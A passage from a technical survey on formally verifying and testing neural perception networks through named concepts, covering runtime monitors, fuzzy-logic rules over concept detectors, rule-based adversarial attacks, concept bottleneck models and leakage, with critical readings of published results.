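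The method also gives up much of the detector's independence. Suppose glare on a wet road makes the encoder produce the same activations for a right-hand bend as for a left-hand one. The characterizer then outputs "no", the head steers left, and the claim is still satisfied. The monitor raises no alarm because the activations look normal. The glare could also make a separate pixel-based detector fail, but that detector would have a chance of recognising the bend. Xie and colleagues advise training the detector separately, but here that can apply only to the characterizer's own few layers, because all its input comes from the encoder of the network it is supposed to check.

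### Later work on proofs from an internal layer

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, studied what to do when the monitor finds activations outside *S*. They used a one-tenth-scale car whose network computes a waypoint from 224-by-224-pixel images. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, which extract local image features. They used no characterizer, so the output had to be safe for all activations in *S*. Whenever the car encountered values outside the recorded limits, they widened *S* and proved the property again.

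They saved time by reusing the limits that the old proof had established for each layer. If the wider *S* still leads to values within the old limits a layer or two later, the rest of the old proof remains valid. In one of their small examples, the old proof limited a neuron to values between 0 and 12. After the input range grew, interval arithmetic gave an upper limit of 12.4, which exceeds the old one, but an exact calculation showed the neuron could reach only 6.2. In four tests on the car's networks, proving the property for the wider set took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time.

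This makes a proof easy to extend, but someone still has to decide whether the new images belong in *S*. If engineers widen the limits after every warning, the monitor will no longer warn about similar images, whether or not the network handled them correctly.

Instead of training a characterizer, engineers can use the labels of the training images directly. In *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, Cheng (2019) trains a network so that its output stays within a tolerance Δ of the correct value even if every activation at an internal layer changes by up to κ. If training fully succeeds, any image whose activations are within κ of a training image's activations gets an output within Δ of that training image's label. The tolerance is needed partly because people don't label consistently. In Cheng's preliminary trials, two attempts to mark the centre of a lane in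 the same 1,280-pixel-wide image often differed by 10 pixels. The guarantee needs no named concept, but it covers only images whose activations are close to those of a training image, and it can't express a general rule about right-hand bends.

Cheng later became more sceptical of proofs like the one for Audi's network. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that deterministic guarantees are infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They propose statistical guarantees instead. A monitor groups recorded activations into boxes according to whether the network's decisions were right or wrong, and for each box, engineers estimate how likely a new input is to break the pattern.

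Such estimates need a lot of data. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Bensalem and colleagues suggest, requires about 23,000 independent samples in a box to show with 99% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the observed rate. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so a motorway recording would need many more than 23,000 frames in the box. Bensalem and colleagues also leave open how to combine the estimates for single boxes with the probability that a new input falls into any box.

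Con_spec also leaves the encoder out of the proof, but its concepts come from CLIP. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) leaves out the whole vision network and verifies the controller and the vehicle's motion under an assumption about that network.

The choice of layer for a cut inside the network is still largely a matter of judgement. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of monitoring methods, notes that they generally come without guidance on which layer to monitor or how to treat activations from familiar inputs that the network got wrong. The lack of guidance on wrongly handled inputs also affects the set *S* in the motorway proof, which includes the activations of every training image, even those for which the network computed a bad waypoint.

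## Logical rules over concept detectors added to a trained network

Cheng and colleagues used a single detector, for the direction of the bend. A rule such as "a red octagonal sign is a stop sign" needs a detector for each concept and a way to combine their outputs. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, attached such detectors to two networks that locate people in photographs. Schwalbe and other colleagues later used such detectors to search for images that break a rule. Despite the word "verification" in the 2022 title, these experiments test rules on images and don't prove them, but they work on networks much too large for most solvers.

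### A half-space for each concept

The standard method comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Like Cheng and colleagues' characterizer, its classifier learns from the activations at one hidden layer, but it is linear. To detect "striped", it trains on labelled photographs of striped objects and random photographs. The network's weights stay frozen, so its outputs don't change. Because the classifier is so simple, a small labelled set can be enough to train it.

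The classifier computes a weighted sum *w* · *z* + *b* from an activation vector *z*, and a sigmoid function turns this sum into a score between 0 and 1. The score is above 0.5 exactly when the sum is positive. The vectors with a positive sum lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they form a *half-space*.

Suppose the layer has two neurons with activations *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the detector for "red" has learned the sum 4*a*₁ − 2*a*₂ − 1. The activations (0.6, 0.3) give 0.8, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.69, so the detector classifies the image as red. A solver can treat "red" as the inequality 4*a*₁ − 2*a*₂ > 1. If the octagon detector uses the same layer, "red and octagonal" is a pair of inequalities, and neither adds ReLU cases to the search.

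High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a detector has learned the right concept. If every octagon in the labelled set is red, a detector for red will pass as a detector for octagons. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately built detectors that relied on such accidental correlations and found them almost as accurate as ordinary ones. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that the detector also varies from one attempt to the next, because it depends on which examples the analyst samples and on randomness in training.

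Even a good detector shows only that the layer contains information about the concept. The rest of the network may ignore that information.

### Rules on scores between 0 and 1

The simplest way to evaluate a rule is to round each score to true or false, but this treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. *Fuzzy logic* keeps the scores and replaces "and", "or" and "if … then" with arithmetic that agrees with ordinary logic when every score is 0 or 1.

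Schwalbe and colleagues compared three versions. They usually read "if *a* then *b*" as "not *a*, or *b*", where "not *a*" has the value 1 − *a*. The last two columns of the table show the results of each version for the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign", with scores of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.3 for stop sign.

| Logic | *a* and *b* | if *a* then *b* | Red and octagonal | Whole rule |
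|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | *a* · *b* | 1 − *a* + *a* · *b* | 0.72 | 0.496 |
| Gödel | min(*a*, *b*) | max(1 − *a*, *b*) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) | min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*) | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In product logic, for example, "red and octagonal" has the value 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72, and the whole rule has the value 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 · 0.3 = 0.496. If values below 0.5 count as violations, this image violates the rule in product and Gödel logic but not in Łukasiewicz logic, so the choice of logic is part of the specification.

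Gödel and product logic also have an alternative version of "if … then", which can give a misleadingly low value when both scores are close to zero. In Gödel logic, it gives 1 if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* otherwise. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.01, neither concept seems to be present, yet the value is 0.01, which looks like a serious violation. The "not *a*, or *b*" version gives 0.98. Schwalbe and colleagues found that the alternative raised many false alarms.

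All of this assumes that scores are comparable between detectors. A detector is *calibrated* if, for example, the concept is present in about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8. Schwalbe and colleagues calibrated their detectors, but this improved the results only slightly.

### Body parts without a person

Schwalbe and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, two networks that draw boxes around objects. Neither network outputs body parts, so the researchers added detectors for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. Each detector runs at every position in a hidden layer and produces a coarse map of where its concept appears.

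The main rule is that any pixel showing a body part must belong to a person. A pixel's person score is the score of the box that covers it. If the arm detector gives a pixel 0.8 and no box covers it, product logic gives the rule a value of 1 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.2. The alarm value is 1 minus this, or 0.8. The alarm should reveal people the network missed. It needs no labels, so it can run while the network is in use.

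To judge a whole image, Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the alarm values over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and took the highest average. They counted an image as faulty if missed person pixels filled at least half of any such window.

The alarms were moderately informative. For a randomly chosen pair of one faulty and one fault-free image, the probability that the faulty image had the higher alarm value was about 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and up to 0.70 for EfficientDet (chance is 0.5). For single pixels, the probability was 0.83 to 0.85.

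For EfficientDet, Schwalbe and colleagues report an alarm threshold that caught at least 98% of the faulty images, with at least 60% of the alarms justified. They give the share of faulty images as 27.7%, but that figure seems to apply only to Mask R-CNN. EfficientDet's results on a measure that strongly favours catching every fault suggest that its share was nearly 60%. If so, a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would do about as well.

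A stricter threshold seems more useful. It caught only about a tenth of EfficientDet's faulty images, but at least 95% of its alarms were justified, so an engineer could use it to choose images for inspection.

Fuzzy logic helped mainly when nobody had tuned the alarm threshold. The *F1 score* combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of faults caught, and its best value is 1. At the default threshold of 0.5, rounding gave F1 scores of about 0.15 for Mask R-CNN and 0.42 for EfficientDet, while the best fuzzy versions reached 0.30 and 0.59. With the best threshold for each version, fuzzy logic's advantage shrank to about 0.01.

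The concept detectors were weak. Mask R-CNN's intersection over union (the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover) was 0.42 for eyes and only 0.12 for wrists, so some alarms probably came from detections of body parts that weren't there.

Schwalbe and colleagues also averaged the rule's value over all pixels and images to compare the two networks. Mask R-CNN scored at least 0.991 and EfficientDet at most 0.988. Both figures are high partly because most pixels show no body part, and the rule is true at those pixels whatever the network does. The ranking is more informative, and it was the same for every version of the rule they tried.

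A second rule required every detected person to have a body part. It was meant to find boxes drawn where there was nobody. Such boxes were rare, at 1.6% for Mask R-CNN and 0.03% for EfficientDet, and the best F1 score was only about 0.25.

The images that violated the main rule most severely helped with debugging. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew boxes that were too small around partly hidden people, and seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest adding training images to correct such errors.

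### Searching for an image that breaks a rule

Photographs in a test set reveal only the violations that occur in them. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, October 2025) proposes changing the photographs to find more violations. The method adapts the *adversarial attack*, a search for the smallest change to an image that makes a network give a wrong answer.

They define a *concept-based property* as one or more "if … then" rules joined by "and". In each rule, if all the listed concepts or negated concepts hold, then at least one of the listed output classes or negated classes must hold. Any logical formula over concepts and classes can be rewritten this way. For example, "every stop sign is octagonal" becomes "if not octagonal, then not stop sign".

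To break the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign", the attack must find an image for which the "red" and "octagonal" detectors are both still positive but the network no longer outputs "stop sign". Fuzzy logic makes this search practical because it turns the rule's value into an arithmetic function of the pixels. A program can then calculate how to change each pixel to lower that value, make a small change and repeat.

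An attack can also break a rule without changing the network's label. The rule "if not octagonal, then not stop sign" fails if the network still outputs "stop sign" but the octagon detector stops responding. An attack that only tries to change the label would miss this inconsistency.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that their attack's target set, the outputs that count as success, is no larger than an ordinary attack's. An ordinary attack on the label "stop sign" succeeds with any other output. An attack on the rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" succeeds with such an output only if the detectors also detect red and octagonal, so its target set is contained in the ordinary attack's. If the rule's condition is always true, the two sets are equal, so the ordinary attack is a special case.

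They describe this as a smaller search space and expect a more efficient search. But the program still has to search the same images around the photograph, and an image that breaks the rule may be harder to find when there are fewer of them. The smallest change that breaks the rule is at least as large as the smallest change that removes the label.

This was a position paper without experiments. Dankworth and Schwalbe expected rule violations to be few but informative, and therefore useful for retraining.

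A successful attack refutes the rule for the chosen detectors, but it doesn't show whether the network or a detector made the error. If the changed image no longer looks red to a person but the detector still detects red, the network may be right to reject it. Dankworth and Schwalbe think detectors are probably easier to fool than the relation between concepts and labels.

A failed attack proves nothing, because the program tries only some of the possible images and another search might still find a counterexample.

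Dankworth and Schwalbe sketch a method that could go further. It starts with the half-spaces in the later layers and works backwards to a region that must contain every counterexample. If that region were empty, the rule would be proved. But each ReLU can bend the region's boundary, so the region may break into a very large number of pieces. The same growth in cases slows down complete verifiers.

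### Retraining against a planted shortcut

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) published the experiments a year later in *Attack logics, not outputs*, a paper with the same main title. They tested whether attacks on rules can help remove a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but has nothing to do with its meaning. They used datasets of handwritten digits and German road signs, and made a third by adding a small coloured rectangle to each road-sign image. Each class had its own colour, so a network could learn the colours and ignore the signs.

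The concept detectors for road signs were trained on 7,227 artificial images that freely combined shapes, colours and symbols, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. Detectors trained on real road signs could not have learned to tell the octagon from the word "STOP", because the two always occur together. The rules included "a sign is a stop sign exactly if it is octagonal, red and has the stop symbol". The attack used Gödel logic.

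Dankworth and colleagues retrained five types of network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They compared attacks on rules to PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard attack on the label. As a control, they reversed their attack so that it made the rules more true. The table gives the average F1 scores on the original data for networks first trained with the coloured rectangles.

| Network | No retraining | PGD | Attack on rules | Reversed attack |
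|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Retraining helped the four networks that had done badly, but retraining with PGD or the reversed attack produced nearly all of the same improvement. The rules themselves added at most 0.02. Dankworth and colleagues call the improvement over PGD significant for most networks, but for ResNet-8 and VGG-16 it was smaller than the variation between runs. The best evidence comes from the vision transformer, where the gain was 0.013 with a standard deviation of about 0.008.

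They also don't say whether the clean images used for retraining contained the rectangles. If these images had none, further training on them could explain much of the recovery without any attack.

Retraining on rule violations also protected networks against PGD, though not as well as retraining on PGD images. For road signs without rectangles, it raised F1 scores on PGD images from at most 0.11 to between 0.66 and 0.94, but retraining on PGD images was clearly better for three of the five networks. Retraining on images from the reversed attack gave similar protection to retraining on rule violations, so much of the benefit probably came from training on altered images of any kind.

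Dankworth and colleagues allowed the attacks to make large changes, setting ε to 0.3. That is almost ten times the 8/255 used for one of the provable networks in the 2026 verification competition, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both cases.

In a further test, a small language model had to recognise vulnerable functions in program code, and the rule linked concepts such as a missing bounds check to the answer "vulnerable". The average F1 score rose from 0.569 to 0.587 after retraining on rule violations and fell to 0.423 after retraining on ordinary attacks. The rise was well within the variation between runs, so the clearer result is that retraining on rule violations avoided the drop caused by retraining on ordinary attacks.

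### High compliance from failing detectors

Dankworth and colleagues also measured *rule compliance*, the average share of rules that a network satisfies per image. They warn that this measure can be misleading because a rule is trivially true whenever its "if" part is false. Their results for VGG-16 on road signs are a serious example of this problem.

After VGG-16 was retrained on rule violations, the F1 score of its stop-symbol detector fell from 0.90 to 0.02. Retraining had changed the hidden activations, but the detector still used its old weights. Even so, rule compliance rose from 0.910 to 0.956. Most road signs aren't stop signs, so a detector that almost never reports the stop symbol rarely breaks the stop-sign rule.

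Some detectors were inaccurate from the start. Octagon detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.98 on all five networks, but those for the stop symbol ranged from 0.20 on the vision transformer to 0.90 on VGG-16. The stop-symbol detectors may have done worse partly because symbols were much rarer than shapes in the artificial images, where some appeared only about 15 times. Results from a rule that depends on the vision transformer's stop-symbol detector are weak evidence about actual stop symbols.

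### Labelled examples or English words

Dankworth and Schwalbe prefer labelled examples to Con_spec, which takes its concepts from English words and CLIP. They argue that text embeddings can be ambiguous and may fail to separate terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon". They also object that Con_spec reads all its concepts from one fixed layer, while simple visual concepts may be clearer in earlier layers and fade in later ones.

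The concern about circles and octagons is plausible, and labelled examples can work well for shapes. In the 2026 experiments, the detectors for circles and octagons had F1 scores of at least 0.96 on the artificial signs before retraining. But neither paper tests CLIP on the same images, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Labelled examples can also be ambiguous, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found. Somebody has to collect them for every new concept, whereas a text embedding needs only a phrase.

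Some experience supports the objection to using a single layer. Cheng and colleagues couldn't detect traffic in adjacent lanes from a late layer, and Schwalbe and colleagues attached their eye detectors one layer earlier than their arm detectors in both networks. But using several layers is also a problem, because a concept may not keep the same meaning in all of them. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that concept vectors from different layers can be inconsistent.

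Reading concepts from earlier layers also makes proofs harder, because the formula must include more of the network, as it would for Cheng and colleagues' characterizer. An attack runs the whole network, so the detector can read a concept from whichever layer works best. The argument against a fixed layer is therefore stronger for testing a rule than for proving one.

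## Concept bottleneck models: checking rules over a layer of named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first computes a value for each named concept, such as "red" or "octagonal", then computes its output from those values alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design for modern image networks. By contrast, a concept detector attached to a finished network can show that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information to compute its output.

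A concept bottleneck model has the form *f*(*g*(*x*)). The map *g* turns an image *x* into a list of concept values, and *f*, which now denotes only the head, turns that list into the output. A rule about concepts and outputs is then a rule about *f*, which can be very small.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training image needs labels for its concepts as well as for the final answer. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept's labels. They compare three training schemes:

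- *Independent* training fits *g* to the concept labels and fits *f* to the final answers using the true concept labels as input. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- *Sequential* training fits *g* in the same way, then fits *f* to *g*'s predictions, so *f* can adapt to *g*'s mistakes.
- *Joint* training fits both parts at once and minimises the error in the final answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets *g* depart from the concept labels where this improves the final answer.

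One test used 36,369 knee X-rays. The model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. The knee column gives the root mean square error in the grade, and the bird columns give the share of wrong answers.

| Training | Knee grade | Bird species | Bird concepts |
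|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on knees. It also let a person correct the model while it was in use. Replacing two concept values with a radiologist's reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues set λ too low in joint training, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. The head had apparently learned to use the concept neurons for information other than the labelled concepts.

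### Proving a rule about the head

For a bottleneck model, a claim about concepts takes the form

for all *c* in *C*, *P*(*c*, *f*(*c*)),

where *C* is a set of concept vectors and *P* is a rule such as "if red and octagonal, then stop sign". The solver never sees the image or the map *g*. In the bird model, *f* is a single linear layer with about 22,600 parameters and no ReLU neurons, so linear programming can determine whether some concept vector makes a given species the top answer. With ten yes-or-no concepts, a program could simply try all 1,024 combinations. With 112 there are about 5 × 10³³, so it needs a solver.

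The bottleneck can also remove the need for a runtime monitor, which the proof for Audi's network depended on. If *g* outputs probabilities, it maps every image to a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, so a proof over all such vectors covers every image.

Suppose a head for road signs outputs "stop sign" when

2 · red + 2 · octagon + text > 3.5,

where "text" means that the sign has writing on it. If every concept value is exactly 0 or 1, the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" holds, because the sum is at least 4 whenever both concepts are present. The converse holds too. If either concept is missing, the sum is at most 3.

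### Soft and hard concept values

The result changes if the head receives *soft* values between 0 and 1. Suppose a concept counts as present when its value is above 0.5. With red = 0.6, octagon = 0.6 and text = 0, the sum is 2.4, below the required 3.5, so the rule fails. The rule would hold if "present" meant a value above 0.875, since 4 · 0.875 = 3.5. The converse also fails, because red = 0.3, octagon = 1 and text = 1 give 3.6, and the head outputs "stop sign" for a sign that doesn't count as red.

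Better weights can't fully fix this. To output "stop sign" exactly when red and octagon are both above 0.5, a head would have to reject the pairs (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) but accept (0.75, 0.75), which lies halfway between them. A linear head that rejects two points also rejects every point on the line segment between them.

The simplest remedy is to round each value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head, which gives *hard* values. The counterexample (0.6, 0.6, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0), the sum is 4, and the proof for exact values applies to every image. Rounding also limits leakage, the information that soft values can carry beyond the concepts they are named for. But the head loses information that might have improved its accuracy, and a tiny change in the image can move a value from 0.49 to 0.51, which flips the rounded value and can change the output.

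The bird models of Koh and colleagues pass *g*'s predictions to the head without rounding them to 0 or 1. Independent training gives the head exact concept labels, but the predictions it receives in use are rarely exactly 0 or 1. A proof for exact values would therefore cover the head's training inputs but not most of its inputs in use.

In sequential and joint training, the head takes *logits* as input, the raw scores that a sigmoid would turn into probabilities. A logit above 0 corresponds to a probability above 0.5, but logits have no upper or lower limit. If the road-sign head used logits, a text score of −10 would outweigh red and octagon scores of 2 each. With unbounded logits, a linear head can satisfy "red and octagonal implies stop sign" only if it gives no weight to any other concept. Engineers could limit the logits to the range seen in training, but they would then need a monitor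 again. When Koh and colleagues gave the jointly trained head probabilities instead, the error on bird species rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, although correcting concepts by hand worked better.

### Learned rules in propositional logic

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) replaces the neural head with rules that ordinary logic software can check. Its model, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), learns a small *rulebook* for each output. Each rule requires some concepts, forbids others and ignores the rest. For a new image, *g* predicts which concepts are present, with each probability rounded at 50%, and a neural network called the *selector* chooses a rule. The output is "yes" if the predicted concepts satisfy that rule.

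Suppose the rulebook for "stop sign" contains two rules, "red and octagon" and "octagon and text". Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ mean that the selector has chosen the first or the second. The model then obeys the formula

(exactly one of *s*₁ and *s*₂) ∧ (stop sign ↔ (*s*₁ ∧ red ∧ octagon) ∨ (*s*₂ ∧ octagon ∧ text)),

where ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "exactly when". A checker looks for true-or-false values that satisfy this formula but break the property. It treats *s*₁ and *s*₂ as free, so a property that passes holds whichever rule the selector chooses.

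"If stop sign, then octagon" passes because both rules require an octagon. "If red and octagon, then stop sign" fails because the selector might choose the second rule for a sign without text. More generally, an output implies a concept if every rule in its rulebook requires that concept. A set of concepts implies an output only if every rule in the output's rulebook is true whenever those concepts are present, which is much harder to achieve.

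Debot and colleagues' model for adding two handwritten digits shows how restrictive this is. It learned a perfect rulebook that has, for each sum, one rule for every pair of digits that adds up to it. A checker can prove that whenever the model outputs 8, the reported digits add up to 8, but it can't prove that the model outputs 8 for a reported 3 and 5, because the selector might choose the rule for 4 and 4.

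The requirement "if a stop sign is in view, decelerate" is harder to check than a prohibition such as "if a stop sign is in view, don't accelerate". If every rule for the output "accelerate" requires the concept "stop sign" to be absent, the model can't accelerate when *g* predicts that one is present.

In practice, the model adds up the selector's probabilities for all the true rules instead of committing to one. The check still covers this because a "yes" needs at least one true rule and a "no" needs at least one false rule, so the formula allows any output the model can produce.

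### A bald man with wavy hair

Debot and colleagues checked constraints on two trained models with a simple program that tries every combination of concepts. For the digit model, they confirmed that no output relies on two different digits in the same image. For a model that describes photographs of celebrities using 12 concepts, they report that the rule "bald implies not wavy hair" holds.

The second result needs the extra premise that *g* never predicts both "bald" and "blond hair" for the same image. Two of the three rules for "wavy hair" forbid "bald", but the third requires all 12 concepts, including both of these. Debot and colleagues treat the third rule as always false because nobody is both bald and blond. However, the formula contains only *g*'s predictions, not this fact about people. If *g* predicted all 12 concepts for an image, the third rule would be true and the model could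 output "wavy hair" for someone it had also classified as bald.

The gap is small and would be easy to close. The selector seems to use the third rule to output "no", so an explicit rule that is false for every combination would serve the same purpose and complete the proof.

### What the selector adds and what it costs

The selector can use information from the image that the concepts don't contain. The table compares CMR with an ordinary bottleneck that has a neural head and with a network that uses no concepts. An example counts as correct only if every output is right.

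| Task | Neural head | CMR | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 97.4% | 97.3% | 83.3% |
| Adding digits, no concepts for 0 and 1 | 72.5% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| Celebrity faces | 50.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Restaurant reviews | 83.7% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

CMR helps most where the concepts are incomplete. When the researchers removed the concepts for 0 and 1, the ordinary bottleneck lost 25 percentage points and CMR lost fewer than three. (The concept-free network's score on digits varied widely between its three runs.)

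This extra accuracy can make the rules meaningless. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any neural classifier, whatever its concepts are. Their proof uses one rule that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept. The selector picks the first rule to output "yes" and whichever of the other two is false to output "no". Such a model could be very accurate, but the selector would determine every output, so a checker could prove nothing about how the concepts affect it.

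To discourage this, training favours rules that resemble the concepts of the images they are used on, but this doesn't always work. In the published rulebook for restaurant reviews, the output "negative" has an always-true rule, a rule that requires "food bad" and a rule that forbids it. The selector can therefore produce either answer, whatever the concepts are. The rules for "positive" have the same defect, so no checker could prove any link between the concepts and either output, even though the model is right on 85.1% of reviews. Someone has to inspect a rulebook to find out whether it supports useful proofs.

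### Rules for the concepts themselves

Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, also use rules to predict concepts from other concepts. In one learned rule for birds, the absence of "yellow throat" implies "black throat". The model learns an order for the concepts, and the rule for each concept may use only earlier ones, which prevents circular definitions. A neural network predicts the concepts at the start of the order directly from the image.

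Their example of a constraint that a checker could handle is "if black wings, then not white wings and not pigeon". If every rule for "white wings" forbids "black wings", a checker can prove that the model never reports both. The bald-and-blond case needed a premise of this kind. But the method can't supply one when both concepts are at the start of the chain, because the neural network may report any combination of them.

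Debot and colleagues measure the new model's accuracy and the effect of corrections, but report no verification results. On four datasets, the model predicted concepts about as accurately as competing models. Correcting one concept could also correct others that depend on it, so corrections helped far more than in a model that predicts each concept separately. The new model still has a selector for each rulebook and needs only two rules per concept to match any neural classifier, so its rules can become as uninformative as CMR's.

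### Completeness and soundness in the Neural Concept Verifier

The "verifier" in *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) is a neural classifier and does not produce proofs of the kind solvers do. A pretrained map *g* with fixed weights computes the concept values. A second network, the *prover*, selects a small subset of the concepts for each image, 32 for photographs and 12 for computer-generated scenes. The verifier receives only the selected values and either assigns the image a class or rejects it.

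During training, an adversarial prover selects concepts that are likely to mislead the verifier. It can hide concepts but can't change their values. The verifier learns to answer correctly from the helpful prover's selection and to avoid wrong answers on the adversarial prover's selection. After training, only the helpful prover is used.

Turan and colleagues report *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness is the verifier's ordinary accuracy, the probability that it predicts the right class from the helpful selection. Soundness is the probability that it either predicts the right class or rejects when given the adversary's selection. On ImageNet, completeness was 67.0% and soundness 99.94%, while a standard image network's accuracy was 76.0%. On COCOLogic, a set of photographs whose classes follow logical rules, completeness was 75.4% and soundness 97.9%, while the standard network's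 accuracy was 65.8%. On two sets of computer-generated scenes, soundness was 100%.

In a solver, soundness means never certifying a false claim. Here, a score of 100% means that one trained adversary never caused a wrong answer on the test images. For each image, the adversary makes one selection of 32 concepts from a vocabulary of 1,000. There are more than 10⁶⁰ possible selections, and a stronger adversary might find a misleading one. A formal proof would have to cover all of them and all possible concept values. The verifier for photographs has only two layers, so a solver could attempt such a proof, but Turan and colleagues don't try one.

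Soundness can also be high for a poor classifier, because a verifier that rejected everything would have 100% soundness. On small photographs in 100 classes, an earlier version of the method that selects pixels had a soundness of 96.3% but a completeness of only 15.3%.

The method does come with a mathematical guarantee, inherited from earlier work on such games. It concerns *precision*, which is the probability that another image with the same selected concept values belongs to the same class. For two equally common classes, let ε_c be the larger of the two classes' error rates on helpful selections, and ε_s the larger on misleading ones. Then

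precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − *r*ε_s / (1 − ε_c + *r*ε_s).

The factor *r* grows if the adversary is weak compared with the helpful prover, or if misleading features can be concentrated in a few images of one class and spread over many of the other. With ε_c = 2% and ε_s = 0.1%, precision is at least 97.9% when *r* = 1, but the bound drops to 47.5%, below chance, when *r* = 1,000. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that the quantities behind *r* can't in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theory as motivation for their method.

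### The unproved map from pixels to concepts

None of these methods proves that *g* reports the right concepts. Let *c*\*(*x*) be the concepts that are really present in image *x*. A proof about the head establishes *P*(*c*, *f*(*c*)) for every concept vector in *C*. If *g* always outputs a vector in *C*, it follows that

for all *x*, *P*(*g*(*x*), *f*(*g*(*x*))).

What an engineer wants is

for all *x*, *P*(*c*\*(*x*), *f*(*g*(*x*))).

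The step from the first line to the second is valid if *g*(*x*) and *c*\*(*x*) agree on the concepts in the rule. A solver can't check that they agree, because nobody has a formula for *c*\*. The smaller concepts that make up "stop sign" lack definitions, just as "stop sign" itself does.

Which mistakes by *g* matter depends on the rule. Checking "red and octagonal implies stop sign" can go wrong when *g* misses one of the two concepts on a real stop sign, while checking "stop sign implies octagonal" can go wrong when *g* reports an octagon where there is none.

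Estimating how often *g* is wrong requires labelled images. In the sequential and independent bird models, the average concept was wrong in 3.4% of test photographs. If a rule used two such concepts, at least one could be wrong in up to 6.8% of photographs. For CMR on celebrity faces, 13.2% of concept predictions were wrong. Even when *g* is accurate, it can rely on accidental correlations, as can detectors added to a trained network.

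A mistake by *g* can also do more harm than a mistake by a separate specification network. If the detector in a NESAL property misses a stop sign, the driving network may still recognise the sign and brake. In a bottleneck model, the head receives only *g*'s output, so the same miss also hides the sign from the head.

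## Whether a concept neuron means what its name says

Researchers usually judge *g*, the map from images to concepts, by concept accuracy, which is the share of test images on which the rounded value matches the label. But a neuron can have high concept accuracy and still encode information unrelated to its concept, or depend on the wrong part of the image.

### A "red" neuron that gives away the class

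Even a neuron with perfect concept accuracy can have leakage, which means that its output carries information beyond the concept and the head uses it. Suppose a dataset contains four kinds of road sign. Stop and no-entry signs are red, while motorway and parking signs are blue. The "red" neuron outputs 0.9 for stop signs, 0.7 for no-entry signs, 0.3 for motorway signs and 0.1 for parking signs. Rounding gives the right colour every time, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the exact value also identifies the sign, so the head can output "stop sign" whenever the neuron's output exceeds 0.8, without using any other concept.

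*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage through *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A neuron has *task leakage* if it reveals more about the final answer than the true concept does. In the example, the true colour reveals one bit about which of the four signs is in view, and the neuron reveals two. *Inter-concept leakage* occurs when a neuron reveals too much about some other concept. The true colour reveals 0.31 bits about whether the sign is octagonal, and the neuron reveals 0.81.

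This doesn't invalidate a proof that covers every value from 0 to 1. A solver can prove "if stop sign, then red" for this head, and the rule is true of all four signs. But it can't prove "if stop sign, then octagonal", because the head also outputs "stop sign" when red = 0.9 and octagonal = 0. The head classifies every sign correctly for a reason that the rule doesn't mention. Leakage can also turn a correction into an error. If the neuron outputs 0.4 for a faded no-entry sign and a person changes it to 1, the head outputs "stop sign".

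### Penalising the extra information

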